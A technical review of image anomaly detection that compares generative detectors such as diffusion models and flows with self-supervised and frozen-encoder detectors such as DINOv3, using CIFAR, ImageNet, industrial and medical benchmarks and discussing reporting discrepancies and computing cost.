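| DINOv3 encoder | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, ReSCOPED | ImageNet-200, Mahalanobis | ImageNet-200, ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.864 | 0.864 | 0.707 | 0.614 |
| Base | 0.923 | 0.919 | 0.797 | 0.834 |
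| Large | 0.970 | 0.969 | 0.887 | 0.882 |

With the large encoder, both detectors beat SSD's 0.906 by about six points when CIFAR-10 was the normal data and CIFAR-100 the anomalies. The improvement was greater with the datasets swapped, where ReSCOPED reached 0.943, compared with 0.696 for SSD and 0.657 for DUO.

On ImageNet-200, the difference between the two detectors shrank from 0.093 to 0.037 and then to 0.005 as the encoder grew. This agreement is informative because, at an AUROC of 0.887, one detector could still have scored well above the other, which is impossible when both are nearly perfect. However, the comparison covers only two detectors and three encoders, and neither detector was consistently better. The Gaussian scored higher on the small encoder and ReSCOPED scored higher on the base one.

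For the tests on the small datasets, Barkley and colleagues first shrank every image to 32 × 32 pixels to guard against the resizing error that Heng and colleagues had found. They used some anomalies to choose ReSCOPED's noise level, by testing house numbers against faces, and both datasets reappear in the main tests. This probably matters little, because a broad range of noise levels worked well across 59 combinations of encoder and task. They say that earlier diffusion detectors, including a 2025 method by Ding and colleagues that also models representations, needed tuning for each dataset.

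A newer or larger encoder did not improve every result. On house numbers against CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis detector's score fell slightly, from 0.997 with the small encoder to 0.983 with the large one. At the base size, DINOv3 scored much higher than its predecessor DINOv2 on house numbers (0.990 vs. 0.829) but lower on CIFAR-100 (0.923 vs. 0.952).

### Geometric transformations on a diffusion model

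*GEPC* (Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues, 2026) keeps the generative model working on pixels and uses the flips, rotations and shifts of self-supervised detectors. It applies these transformations only when testing an image, so the diffusion model needs no extra training.

The method rests on a property of symmetric distributions. Suppose that normal images are as likely after a transformation P as before it, so that p(Py) = p(y) for every image y. Let s(y) be the gradient of the log density, which a diffusion model estimates. Differentiating both sides gives

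P⁻¹ s(Py) = s(y).

In words, transforming the image, computing the gradient and undoing the transformation gives the same result as computing the gradient directly. GEPC measures how far the diffusion model departs from this rule:

r(y) = ‖P⁻¹ s(Py) − s(y)‖² / ‖s(y)‖².

It averages r over a few noise levels and seven transformations: two flips, rotations by 90 and 180 degrees, one-pixel shifts in two directions, and the identity. Training constrains the network only near its training images, so Rouzoumka and colleagues expect the rule to hold approximately there and break down elsewhere.

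The method assumes that rotated images are about as normal as upright ones, which is nearly the opposite of the reasoning behind rotation prediction. The assumption is plausible for satellite photographs but not for pictures of horses or faces. The method can still work on such pictures, because it learns from normal examples how large r usually is. Rouzoumka and colleagues accept that it may do worse when images have a strong orientation.

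An example the paper uses to motivate the method also shows a gap in the argument. For a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the gradient at x is −(x − μ)/σ². If the transformation reverses the sign of x, the squared difference before dividing by ‖s(y)‖² is 4‖μ‖²/σ⁴. This shows that the distribution is off-centre, which the average length of the gradient does not. But the difference is the same for every x, so in this example it would be useless to a detector, which has one model and has to tell inputs apart.

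The experiments used one diffusion model, trained on CelebA faces, for every dataset. GEPC averaged 0.908 over nine dataset pairs, slightly below DiffPath's 0.918 with the same model. When faces were the normal data, GEPC separated them perfectly from the other three datasets, but it scored only 0.554 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

A model trained on faces has learned nothing specific to either CIFAR dataset, so the low figure does not show how well GEPC could work with a model trained on CIFAR-10. Rouzoumka and colleagues also list a 2021 energy model that was trained on CIFAR-10 and reached 0.830 on this pair, well above the corrected likelihoods.

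GEPC can also show where in an image the rule fails. It used a model trained on ordinary photographs to examine radar images of the sea, and gave low values over open water and high values at ships and their wakes. Open water looks much the same from every angle, so these images suit the method unusually well.

### Training a generator with a pretext task

Self-supervision can also guide the generator's training. *Discriminative-Generative Representation Learning for One-Class Anomaly Detection* (Xia, Pan and colleagues, 2021) does this with a GAN whose generator has an encoder that compresses an image into a code and a decoder that rebuilds the image from that code.

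The generator learns to reproduce the pixels of upright images. When given a rotated image, it learns to produce an image that the GAN's discriminator classifies as both real and upright. It doesn't have to match the original pixels in this case, because the original orientation may be impossible to recover, as with birds in flight.

On the one-vs-rest CIFAR-10 test, the rotation task raised the average AUROC from 0.727 to 0.801. The anomaly score was still reconstruction error, measured on both the pixels and the code. The gains depended strongly on the class:

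| Normal class | Pixel reconstruction only | With the rotation task |
|---|---|---|
| Horses | 0.702 | 0.884 |
| Trucks | 0.701 | 0.872 |
| Automobiles | 0.733 | 0.876 |
| Ships | 0.859 | 0.862 |
| Birds | 0.708 | 0.732 |
| Airplanes | 0.794 | 0.746 |

Horses and automobiles were also among the best classes for the geometric-transformation method, and birds and airplanes were among the harder ones. The generator therefore seems to have inherited the pretext task's strengths and weaknesses.

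Xia and colleagues got a higher average, 0.814, when they ignored the generator and applied a Dirichlet score to the rotation predictions of the classifier that guided it. The reconstruction score was faster, at 121 images a second compared with 33 for the Dirichlet score. The paper names the geometric-transformation method among its baselines, but its CIFAR-10 results omit that method's 0.860, which is higher than the average for either version.

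The hybrid was also weak on some industrial defects. It averaged 0.80 on a collection of factory products, two points more than the best other method in the comparison, but scored only 0.52 on carpets. Xia and colleagues attribute its trouble with textures and tiny faults to its use of reconstruction error.

A more recent proposal makes the pretext task itself a density model. Huang (2026), in *Gaussian Joint Embeddings For Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, starts from two views of an image, such as a visible part and a hidden part, with representations z_c and z_t. The training loss is

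−log p(z_c, z_t) = −log p(z_t | z_c) − log p(z_c).

The first term on the right rewards predicting the hidden part from the visible part, as ordinary self-supervision does. The second term is the density of a representation, which a detector could use directly. Huang shows that standard contrastive learning is a limiting case of a version with many Gaussians.

Such a model cannot be trained simply by reducing the average squared Mahalanobis distance if the covariance matrix comes from the same batch of images as the distances, because that average then always equals the number of dimensions. Huang proposes several ways round this and tests the result on synthetic data, on learning features for CIFAR-10 and on generating handwritten digits. The experiments show that one network can supply both features and a density, but they do not measure how well the density detects anomalies.

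### A density hidden in the encoder

An ordinary self-supervised encoder may already contain a density. Balestriero, Ballas and colleagues (2025) argue this in *Gaussian Embeddings* for joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which are networks that learn to make the representation of one view of an image predictable from that of another. They use "JEPA" broadly, to include contrastive learning and DINOv2.

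Training also keeps the representations spread out to avoid the kind of collapse seen in Deep SVDD. In many methods, this pushes them towards a Gaussian distribution. Samples of a high-dimensional Gaussian lie in a thin shell, so the representations end up spread almost evenly over a sphere.

Normal images are not spread evenly over the space of pixels. To spread them evenly over a sphere, the encoder has to stretch the crowded regions more than the sparse ones, and the amount of stretching then reveals the density. Let J(x) be the matrix of derivatives of the encoder's output with respect to the pixels. Its singular values σ₁, σ₂, … are the factors by which the encoder stretches small changes in different directions. If no two images share a representation, the rule for changing variables gives

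density of the representation = p(x) / (σ₁ σ₂ σ₃ …).

The left side is constant on the sphere, so p(x) must be proportional to the product of the singular values. Taking logarithms gives the quantity that Balestriero and colleagues call JEPA-SCORE:

JEPA-SCORE(x) = log σ₁ + log σ₂ + log σ₃ + …

A higher value means a more common image, so the anomaly score is the negative of that value. In Le Lan and Dinh's one-dimensional example, the encoding u = x² made the data uniform, and its derivative, 2x, is the original density.

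Real encoders do give different images the same or nearly the same representation, since training rewards them for treating altered copies alike. The rule then constrains only a total over all the images that share a representation. Suppose two such images have densities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the encoder stretches their surroundings by s₁ and s₂. An even spread requires only that

0.9/s₁ + 0.1/s₂ = 1,

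if we set the constant density to 1. Stretching both by 1 meets this condition, although it hides the difference between them. So does stretching the common image by 0.95 and the rare one by 1.9, which puts them in the wrong order.

Balestriero and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity. Their main theorem avoids it by assuming that images with the same representation are altered copies of one original, and it gives the density of the originals. This assumption is doubtful in the cases that matter for anomaly detection, because an anomaly may share a representation with a normal image.

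Even a perfect JEPA-SCORE would be a density over pixels, so it would still depend on how the images are encoded and could still favour smooth ones. Any advantage over a flow's likelihood would have to come from the errors that an encoder makes or avoids in practice.

The sign is the opposite of that in EigenScore and DUO, which treat a strong response to small changes as evidence of an anomaly, because the networks do different jobs. A denoiser should map many noisy versions of a familiar image to nearly the same result, so it responds weakly to small changes in that image. An encoder that spreads its outputs evenly has to separate familiar images from one another, so it responds strongly.

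### Tests of JEPA-SCORE

On artificial data from mixtures of Gaussians, where the density is known, JEPA-SCORE's correlation with the true log density ranged from 0.64 to 0.94. More training data usually raised the correlation, but in 256 dimensions it fell from 0.82 with 512 examples to 0.76 with 4,096.

Balestriero and colleagues ranked the photographs within ImageNet classes by likelihood. The images ranked most and least likely were similar across four quite different encoders. In bird classes, flying birds had high likelihoods and sitting birds had low ones.

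Their outlier test compares 5,000 images from each of several datasets. Handwritten digits and pictures of galaxies tended to receive lower values than ImageNet photographs, as they should. However, both sets of anomalies look very different from photographs, and the results are plots of the distributions, without AUROCs. Testing house numbers against CIFAR-10 would be more demanding, because many other density models have failed to recognize house numbers as anomalies.

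JEPA-SCORE also poses a practical difficulty because it measures how common an image is in the encoder's training data, which may have little to do with the images a user considers normal. *Beyond Generative Priors* (Park and Um, 2026) illustrates this with CIFAR-10 and a DINOv2 encoder. Of the 25 images with the lowest scores, 60% were birds and 24% were airplanes, and many of these were ostriches and stealth aircraft. This suits the paper's goal of generating rare images, but a detector with CIFAR-10 as its normal data would raise false alarms on them.

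A user could train the encoder on the normal images alone, or learn which values are usual for them. The calculation would still be slow, because the matrix of derivatives has one column for every pixel value and one row for every feature. Park and Um found the full calculation too slow to repeat while generating images, so they approximate it with about ten of the largest singular values.

Some newer encoders should fit the theory better. *LeJEPA* (2025) describes a training method that explicitly enforces the Gaussian distribution the derivation assumes. *LeCellModel* (2026) applies the same kind of training to gene activity in single cells and uses JEPA-SCORE to measure density. For images, the method still lacks the basic comparison with other detectors.

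### What an encoder leaves out

If an encoder gives an anomaly and a normal image the same representation, no detector that works on those features can separate them. Li and colleagues show how easily this happens with supervised features. They trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, and tested it on dogs. The classifier's task did not require it to tell dogs from cats, and the features of the two overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 0.537.

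To estimate how much information is missing from larger encoders, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate the features of normal images from those of anomalies. This requires examples of the anomalies, which a real user wouldn't have, but the result suggests how well a detector could do at best. Even with the largest DINOv2 encoder, the classifier's AUROC on a difficult set of unfamiliar ImageNet objects was more than five points short of perfect. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

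Most of the loss occurred because the Mahalanobis distance counts all the features an encoder computes. Some of these features distinguish the anomalies, but many do not. Li and colleagues used examples of the anomalies to select a few useful directions in feature space, which raised the AUROC by more than ten points on average for four classifiers trained on ImageNet. Directions chosen for one kind of anomaly made detection worse for others, so no single selection is best for all of them.

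Self-supervised encoders can also miss some kinds of anomaly. Training a network to match copies of an image with altered colours encourages it to ignore colour, so it may miss a wire of the wrong colour. The choice of transformations during pretraining is therefore still an assumption about anomalies, even when the person who later fits the density doesn't know what was chosen.

But discarding information can also help. Li and colleagues imagine a collection with equal numbers of dogs and cats, but 1,000 breeds of dog and only 10 of cat. Each dog breed is then a hundred times rarer than each cat breed, so a density that distinguishes breeds will rate every dog as much more anomalous than every cat. If the user wants to find animals that are neither dogs nor cats, a representation that keeps the species and discards the breed works better.

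### Better densities, worse detectors

Improving the density model does not reliably improve detection, even when the representation stays the same. Li and colleagues fitted a mixture of Gaussians, one per class, to the ImageNet features of the classifier ResNet-50. They then gradually replaced the fitted covariance matrix with the identity matrix, which treats every direction alike. The model fit new normal images less and less well, while its AUROC for detecting unfamiliar objects rose steadily.

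Their one-dimensional example shows how this is possible. Normal data follow a bell curve centred on 0, and anomalies follow one centred on 2, both with variance 1. The perfect density of the normal data flags values far from 0 on either side, and its AUROC is 0.855. If a model instead places the centre of the normal data far to the left, it describes the data very badly but ranks larger values as more anomalous, which raises the AUROC to 0.921.

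The bad model wins because the direction of its error happens to help it detect these anomalies. If the anomalies were centred on −2 instead, its AUROC would fall to 0.079, while the perfect density would still score 0.855. The example shows that the likelihood a model assigns to normal data is a poor guide for choosing between detectors, as the density-ratio argument implies.

Real flows behave similarly. Li and colleagues trained RealNVP flows of different sizes on CelebA faces and used CIFAR-10 images as the anomalies. The flows with the worst likelihoods detected anomalies poorly, but beyond a certain point, gains in likelihood lowered the AUROC.

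They also tested a diffusion transformer, an image generator trained on ImageNet that works on a compressed version of each image. Its training loss detected unfamiliar plants and animals fairly well but failed badly on photographs of textures, because the model could often restore noisy textures accurately even though it had never trained on that dataset. Compression alone is evidently not enough, since a compressed version designed for rebuilding images has to keep the texture. The encoders that work well for detection don't have to keep it.

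Järve and colleagues conclude the opposite, that better density estimators detect anomalies better. Their CIFAR-10 results support this, since the diffusion model easily beat the simpler densities, but their ImageNet-200 results do not. The two studies are compatible if a density has to reach a certain quality to be useful, and beyond that the features and the type of anomaly matter more.

### Does the credit belong to the density or the encoder?

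Barkley and colleagues varied the encoder and the detector separately, so the effects of the two can be compared directly. Replacing the small encoder with the large one raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by 11 points on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 and by 18 points on ImageNet-200. With the large encoder in place, replacing the detector's Gaussian with a diffusion model lowered the AUROC by 0.1 and 0.5 points.

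The comparison with SSD supports the same conclusion. SSD and the label-free Mahalanobis detector use the same formula, so the rise from SSD's 0.906 to the detector's 0.970 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 must come from the features. SSD learned its features from CIFAR-10 alone, whereas DINOv3 used a much larger network trained on a very large outside collection of images.

The encoder's training also seems to matter. Barkley and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis detector scored 0.869 on the same pair with a base-sized encoder trained with labels. With three generations of DINO encoders of that size, it scored 0.895, 0.952 and 0.923. The encoders were trained on different sets of images, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of self-supervision.

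Outside images can also inflate a detector's score if they include the anomalies used to test it. Li and colleagues tested 54 pretrained models using ImageNet as the normal data and unfamiliar objects from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection, as the anomalies. Models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which had already been trained on the anomalies, showed a sudden jump in AUROC with hardly any change in ordinary accuracy. DINOv3's training data may likewise include many of the objects that serve as anomalies in the CIFAR tests.

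The Mahalanobis detector is generative by a strict definition, because its anomaly score comes from a Gaussian fitted to the normal data. It could generate new feature vectors, though not images. But a Gaussian is one of the simplest densities, and SSD, which also uses one, counts as a self-supervised detector. The result is a success for generative modelling only if the Mahalanobis detector is classed as generative.

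A stronger case would need an elaborate density model that beats both a Gaussian and nearest neighbours on the same features. ReSCOPED beat the Gaussian by 3.7 points on ImageNet-200 with the base encoder but lost by 9.3 points with the small encoder. The diffusion model of Järve and colleagues came within about a point of nearest neighbours on CIFAR-10 but fell far behind it on ImageNet-200.

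## How large is the gap when the comparison is fair?

A detector built on DINOv3 and a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 differ both in how they compute the anomaly score and in how many images their networks were trained on. A fair comparison changes only one of these.

The table groups results for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by each network's training images. The AUROCs for CSI and SSD come from Sehwag et al., those for EigenScore and DUO from Javid et al., and the rest from Barkley et al.

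| Detector | Kind | Training images | CIFAR-10 normal, CIFAR-100 anomalous | CIFAR-100 normal, CIFAR-10 anomalous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density of states with Glow | Generative | Normal images only | 0.571 | – |
| Energy model (2021) | Generative | Normal images only | 0.830 | – |
| EigenScore | Generative | Normal images only | 0.880 | 0.642 |
| DUO | Generative | Normal images only | 0.876 | 0.657 |
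| CSI | Self-supervised | Normal images only | 0.892 | – |
| SSD | Self-supervised | Normal images only | 0.906 | 0.696 |
| Mahalanobis distance on DINOv3 | Gaussian on a frozen encoder | Large outside collection | 0.970 | – |
| ReSCOPED on DINOv3 | Diffusion model on a frozen encoder | Large outside collection | 0.969 | 0.943 |

When both learn only from the normal images, the self-supervised detector SSD leads the best diffusion detector by 2.6 points in one direction and 3.9 in the other. Replacing SSD's network with a frozen DINOv3 encoder adds another 6.4 and 24.7 points, so the best DINOv3 detector leads the best diffusion detector by 9.0 and 28.6 points. About 70% of the first gap and 86% of the second come from DINOv3's larger network and the images it was trained on.

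The DINOv3 checkpoints that Barkley and colleagues used are labeled LVD-1689M, where "1689M" stands for 1,689 million images. That is about 34,000 images for every one in CIFAR-10's training set.

The remaining lead of three or four points is small, since the sampling error in DUO's results alone is one to two points. Tack and colleagues also changed rotation prediction's score by five points on another test just by changing its network. Nobody has yet compared SSD and DUO with matched networks.

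The gap in 2021 was also much smaller if the energy model is counted. SSD led density of states by more than 33 points on this test, but it led the energy model by less than eight. Even then, the corrected likelihoods understated what generative models could do.

Training on outside images does not make every generative detector perform as well as ReSCOPED. DiffPath, using a pixel diffusion model trained on ImageNet, scored only 0.580 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. But ImageNet is far smaller than DINOv3's training set, and none of these studies tests a pixel diffusion model trained on a comparable number of images.

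Some results are hard to place in the table. *Universal Novelty Detection Through Adaptive Contrastive Learning* (2024) reports 0.924 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 without class labels and 0.937 with them. But the paper uses two networks, one trained from random weights and one pretrained on ImageNet, so the figure does not cleanly measure what self-supervision achieves with the normal images alone.

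### The same detector, different results

Published results for the same detector can differ by more than the gap between the two kinds of detector. The next table compares figures from two papers that appeared six months apart in 2026, with CIFAR-10 as the normal dataset throughout.

| Detector | SVHN, Barkley and colleagues | SVHN, Javid and colleagues | CIFAR-100, Barkley and colleagues | CIFAR-100, Javid and colleagues |
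|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion likelihood | 0.091 | 0.545 | 0.521 | 0.558 |
| DDPM-OOD | 0.390 | 0.944 | 0.536 | 0.618 |
| LMD | 0.992 | 0.821 | 0.604 | 0.601 |
| DiffPath | 0.910 | 0.729 | 0.590 | 0.554 |
| Density of states | 0.955 | 0.752 | 0.571 | 0.504 |
| Typicality | 0.870 | 0.714 | 0.548 | 0.558 |
| WAIC | 0.143 | 0.760 | 0.532 | 0.476 |

Barkley and colleagues copied their baselines from their earlier SCOPED paper. Javid and colleagues followed the test protocol of the EigenScore paper and used official code where it existed. Differences of up to 62 points are much too large to come from the choice of test images.

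Resizing is unlikely to explain the difference between the two papers on SVHN house numbers. CIFAR-10 and SVHN images are both 32 × 32 pixels, so neither set needs shrinking, and enlarging them for a bigger network would blur both equally. Resizing could matter more for CelebA faces, which start out larger. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, LMD scores 0.557 for faces in one paper and 0.834 in the other, so its strong and weak datasets are reversed between the papers.

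A reversed sign doesn't explain the difference between the likelihood figures either. It would turn 0.091 into 0.909, not 0.545. It would also put the two papers' figures on opposite sides of 0.5 when house numbers are normal and CIFAR-10 images are anomalous, but both are above it, at 0.990 and 0.635.

The two figures for DDPM-OOD probably differ because of how reconstruction error was measured. They are close to the 0.979 and 0.402 that Graham and colleagues got with and without the perceptual distance LPIPS, so the lower one probably comes from a version that gives LPIPS little or no weight.

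Subtracting the length of the compressed image greatly improved the likelihood of Heng and colleagues on house numbers. Oddly, it changes the likelihood results of Javid and colleagues by at most two points on any dataset pair. Perhaps their likelihood and file length are on different scales, so that the file length hardly counts.

The choice of diffusion model may explain why the DiffPath figures differ. Both sets of results use a model trained on CelebA, but Javid and colleagues trained theirs with a recipe called EDM. With house numbers as the normal data and faces as the anomalies, DiffPath scores 0.979 in one paper and 0.328 in the other. With a different model or implementation, a nearly perfect detector usually rates the house numbers as more anomalous than the faces.

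These discrepancies affect claims about which detector is best. DUO's 0.986 on house numbers is the highest result in its own paper, but LMD's 0.992 in the other paper is higher. The CIFAR-100 results differ much less between the papers, by at most about eight points for any detector, and all seven detectors score between 0.47 and 0.62. This near-OOD comparison is therefore a safer basis for measuring the gap than the better-known test on house numbers.

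### The one-vs-rest record

On the one-vs-rest CIFAR-10 test, CSI's 0.943 is still strong for a detector that learns only from the normal images, though PANDA reached 0.962 using a network pretrained on ImageNet. Older generative detectors score far lower. *Anomaly Detection via Reverse Distillation from One-Class Embedding* (2022) lists 0.641 for LSA, which combines an autoencoder with a density model of its codes, and 0.657 for OCGAN, a GAN-based detector. Both exceed 0.97 on the handwritten digits of MNIST, so their difficulty is with photographs.

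No recent diffusion detector seems to have a directly comparable result. Neither Javid and colleagues nor Barkley and colleagues ran the one-vs-rest test. The difference of almost 29 points between OCGAN and CSI therefore measures how far older GANs had fallen behind, and is weak evidence about DUO or EigenScore.

The amount of training required may be one reason the result is missing. DUO needs a diffusion model of the normal data, so a full one-vs-rest test would require ten models, each trained on only 5,000 images. Javid and colleagues name scarce normal data as a limitation of their method.

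*Fake It Till You Make It* (2022) used a diffusion-type generator on this test to make artificial anomalies. The method is therefore a hybrid, and its results do not show how well a diffusion model scores images by itself.

Pretraining also complicates comparisons. *Do We Really Need to Learn Representations from In-domain Data* (2021) asks whether a detector has to learn its features from the normal images. Its method averaged 0.938 over the ten classes, slightly less than its closest rival, and each method was better on five of them.

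*SimpleNet* (2023) uses ImageNet pretraining for every method to make its comparison fair. That is the right principle, but those methods include a VAE and AnoGAN, whose original versions learn only from normal images. Comparing SimpleNet's results with CSI's would again mean comparing methods trained on different amounts of data.

### Industrial defects

The ranking might not hold for industrial defects, which are often small faults in texture. The standard benchmark, MVTec AD, contains photographs of factory products and materials such as transistors, wood and carpet. Its images vary little within a category, so the detector does not have to accept many different objects as normal.

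Averaging the error over a whole image works badly for such faults. Suppose a photograph of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels has an error of 1 at every normal pixel and 10 across a scratch of 30 × 30 pixels. The scratch raises the average error by only 0.8% but raises the largest error tenfold. Detectors for industrial defects therefore usually compute a map of anomaly values and base the image's score on the highest ones.

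Chen, Moradi and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Mismatching*, do this with a generative model that works directly on pixels. Flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, trains a network to predict the velocity at which random noise should move to become a normal image. To test an image y, the detector mixes it with noise x₀:

x_t = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · y.

As t goes from 0 to 1, this mixture moves from x₀ to y in a straight line at the velocity y − x₀. The network v, which knows only normal images, predicts a velocity of its own. The anomaly value at each pixel is the squared difference between the two:

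‖v(x_t, t) − (y − x₀)‖².

At a scratch, the straight path leads towards the scratch, while the network's prediction leads towards an undamaged surface. The detector repeats the measurement for several noise samples and can keep the lowest value at each pixel, so a single unlucky sample doesn't cause a false alarm. It then averages over t, giving more weight to the less noisy mixtures. The image's anomaly score is the largest value on the map plus the average of the top 1% of values.

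The method is closely related to reconstruction, even though it does not rebuild the image, because the difference in velocity, multiplied by 1 − t, equals the error in predicting the clean image. Chen and colleagues split its average into the same two parts that Javid and colleagues found for denoising error, so a defect that is smoother than the normal surface could still get a low anomaly value.

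On MVTec AD and VisA, another collection of industrial products, Chen and colleagues describe their detector as competitive with established reconstruction methods, including some that use pretrained encoders. They also report that it beats other flow-matching detectors. Their network learned only from normal images, so this is better evidence for generative models than a comparison where both sides use outside data. However, matching reconstruction methods is easier than beating every detector that uses pretrained features.

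Many industrial detectors combine the two approaches. Dinomaly reconstructs DINO features instead of pixels, and CFLOW-AD fits normalising flows to features from three layers of a frozen encoder. PaDiM fits a Gaussian to such features, while PatchCore stores features of normal patches and finds the nearest match for each test patch. Dinomaly, CFLOW-AD and PaDiM all model the normal data, so it would be misleading to say that the whole group beats generative detection.

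Reconstruction can still fail because a model that rebuilds normal examples may also rebuild abnormal combinations of them, and pretraining does not automatically prevent this. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues, 2026) calls this join blindness. Suppose all normal points lie on either the horizontal or the vertical axis of a plane. A linear autoencoder that reproduces both axes must also reproduce every combination of them, so it rebuilds the point (1, 1) perfectly even though that point is on neither axis. In the paper's digit example, an autoencoder trained on 4s, 5s and 7s can likewise rebuild a 1.

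Their remedy adds a self-supervised task. They disturb a normal example, then train the network to move its output towards the original and away from the disturbed copy. The guarantee holds only for the kinds of disturbance used in training, so the user again has to guess what anomalies look like.

### Medical scans

Medical scans pose a different difficulty because healthy people vary. Ruff and colleagues note that healthy people often differ from one another as much as they differ from patients. A detector has to ignore this normal variation and still find a small lesion.

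*Unsupervised Pathology Detection* (Lagogiannis, Meissen and colleagues, 2023) compared 13 methods on brain scans, chest X-rays and photographs of the retina. For the brain scans, the methods were trained on scans of 652 healthy adults and tested on strokes and tumours in other collections. The researchers left out a type of scan on which most lesions look bright, because a method could do well on it just by picking out bright areas.

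In one study, methods that model the features of a pretrained encoder performed best across a variety of datasets, ahead of earlier methods that reconstruct pixels, such as VAEs and GANs. The feature-based methods included CFLOW-AD, PaDiM and an autoencoder that reconstructs features, and self-supervised pretraining improved them further. The study did not include a diffusion model, so its results support an advantage over older pixel models but not over newer ones.

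*A Multi-Source Ultrasound Benchmark Revealing the Limits of Contemporary Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) includes the diffusion detectors AnoDDPM and DeCo-Diff. PatchCore with DINOv3 features had the highest AUROC in the benchmark's initial comparison, which ran each method with only one random seed. The comparison also has the familiar confound that PatchCore's encoder was pretrained on a huge outside collection of images.

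Diffusion models look better in Abdi, Caetano and colleagues (2025), *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories*. Their detector, SBDDM, tracks an image over five steps as it is turned into noise and measures how the predicted noise changes, much as DiffPath does. In one test the anomalies are classes held out from the same dataset, such as images showing disease, and in another they are entirely different types of medical image. The table gives average AUROCs over six datasets.

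| Detector | Held-out classes | Other types of image |
|---|---|---|
| Glow likelihood | 0.563 | 0.354 |
| Flow with a gradient-based anomaly score | 0.773 | 0.862 |
| Diffusion reconstruction | 0.758 | 0.774 |
| SBDDM, trained on each dataset | 0.778 | 0.983 |
| SBDDM, pretrained on one medical dataset | 0.833 | 0.937 |

Glow's likelihood is inverted on other types of image too, including medical ones, as it was with house numbers. It does worst when COVID-19 scans are the normal data, scoring 0.090. A flow does far better when the detector uses the gradient of the log density instead of the density itself.

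Abdi and colleagues also list an energy model trained with artificial anomalies, which averages 0.798 and 0.979 over only four datasets. Pretrained SBDDM performs almost equally on the same four, averaging 0.809 and 0.978. The study includes no detector like CSI or SSD, so it shows progress among generative models but doesn't measure the gap between them and self-supervised ones.

The pretraining experiment gave a generative detector outside images. With blood cells as the normal data, a diffusion model trained on those cells scored 0.886. Training on about 90,000 pathology images instead gave 0.896, a mix of all the colour datasets in the collection gave 0.775, and ImageNet gave 0.597. Pretraining can therefore help a pixel diffusion model, but the outside images have to resemble the normal ones. Frozen encoders seem less restricted, since PatchCore did well on ultrasound with a general-purpose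 encoder.

### Tuning and the type of anomaly

A detector's rank also depends on how the researcher chooses its settings. To measure this effect, Škvára, Franců and colleagues (2020) trained more than 1.3 million models for *Comparison of Anomaly Detectors*. For each detector, they tried 100 random combinations of settings, then selected the best either with the help of known anomalies or with normal data alone.

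The image datasets were grouped by type of anomaly. CIFAR-10 and SVHN represented semantic anomalies, because their backgrounds vary a lot. MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and three MVTec AD categories represented statistical anomalies, which should have low density under a model of normal images.

| Images | Settings chosen with known anomalies | Settings chosen with normal images only |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical anomalies | VAEs and a close variant lead | Autoencoder-based models and nearest neighbours do well |
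| Semantic anomalies | A GAN trained to match features leads clearly | Deep SVDD leads, and the same GAN comes last |

The GAN's fall from first to last suggests that its top rank depended largely on the known anomalies. Škvára and colleagues suspect that with enough known anomalies, choosing the settings becomes a form of supervised training. Part of the fall may also come from how they select models on normal images. They pick the model that gives those images the lowest anomaly scores, which they can justify in theory only for models with a proper likelihood.

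Several methods did worse when the researchers used a few known anomalies to choose their settings than when they used only normal data, probably because the settings overfit those few examples. Nearest neighbours was among the more robust methods.

The study also shows that researchers can easily create a weak baseline. On 40 datasets of numerical tables, a well-tuned one-class support vector machine had an average rank of 2.9. Restricting it to one common kernel and a fixed setting, as many papers do, worsened its average rank to 8.1 and lowered its AUROC by six points.

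The comparison includes no detector based on a pretext task, which matters for CIFAR-10. The best detector in the study reached only 0.72, even with half of the anomalies available for tuning, while the geometric-transformation method had averaged 0.860 on the one-vs-rest test two years earlier. The study is therefore good evidence that test conditions can change the ranking of generative and classical detectors, but it does not show that they would change the ranking of generative and self-supervised ones.

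The ranking of recent diffusion detectors also depends on the type of anomaly. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, Javid and colleagues report 0.977 for EigenScore and 0.952 for DUO on LSUN scenes. On photographs of textures, DUO reaches 0.947 and EigenScore only 0.756.

### Computing cost

Javid and colleagues also timed the diffusion detectors on a single A100 graphics card, one image at a time. The last column extrapolates their figures to 10,000 images.

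| Detector | Network evaluations per image | Seconds per image | Time for 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPC | 16 | 0.15 | 25 minutes |
| DUO | 197 | 0.28 | 47 minutes |
| DiffPath | 10 | 0.29 | 48 minutes |
| DDPM-OOD | 350 | 3.62 | 10 hours |
| EigenScore | 7,000 | 9.48 | 26 hours |
| LMD | 10,000 | 190.85 | 22 days |

DUO is as fast as DiffPath despite needing almost 20 times as many evaluations, because the GPU can run DUO's evaluations in parallel, while DiffPath has to run its ten in sequence. This advantage would shrink with a large batch of images, which would fully use the GPU with either method.

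Scoring an image with a frozen encoder and the Mahalanobis distance takes one evaluation of the encoder and a short calculation. ReSCOPED adds one evaluation of a small diffusion model and one calculation of its derivative. The number of evaluations is only a rough guide to the total computation, because evaluating a large encoder takes more computation than evaluating a small network. Methods that use pretrained features can also be slow. Lagogiannis and colleagues point out that PaDiM needs a lot of memory and takes a long time per image.

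The difference in setup compute is clearer. In the ultrasound benchmark, PatchCore passed the normal scans through its encoder once and kept 10% of the patch features, while AnoDDPM needed 300,000 training steps. Training DINOv3 took an enormous amount of compute, but that has already been done and any number of users can share the model, whereas a diffusion model trained on one factory's products is usually useful only to that factory.

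Pretraining can reduce the number of normal images needed for diffusion models too. Abdi and colleagues found that, without pretraining, SBDDM needed about 10,000 healthy blood-cell images to approach the performance of the version pretrained on pathology images. A hospital with fewer images would do better to reuse the pretrained model and fit only a simple density to the anomaly scores of its own normal images.
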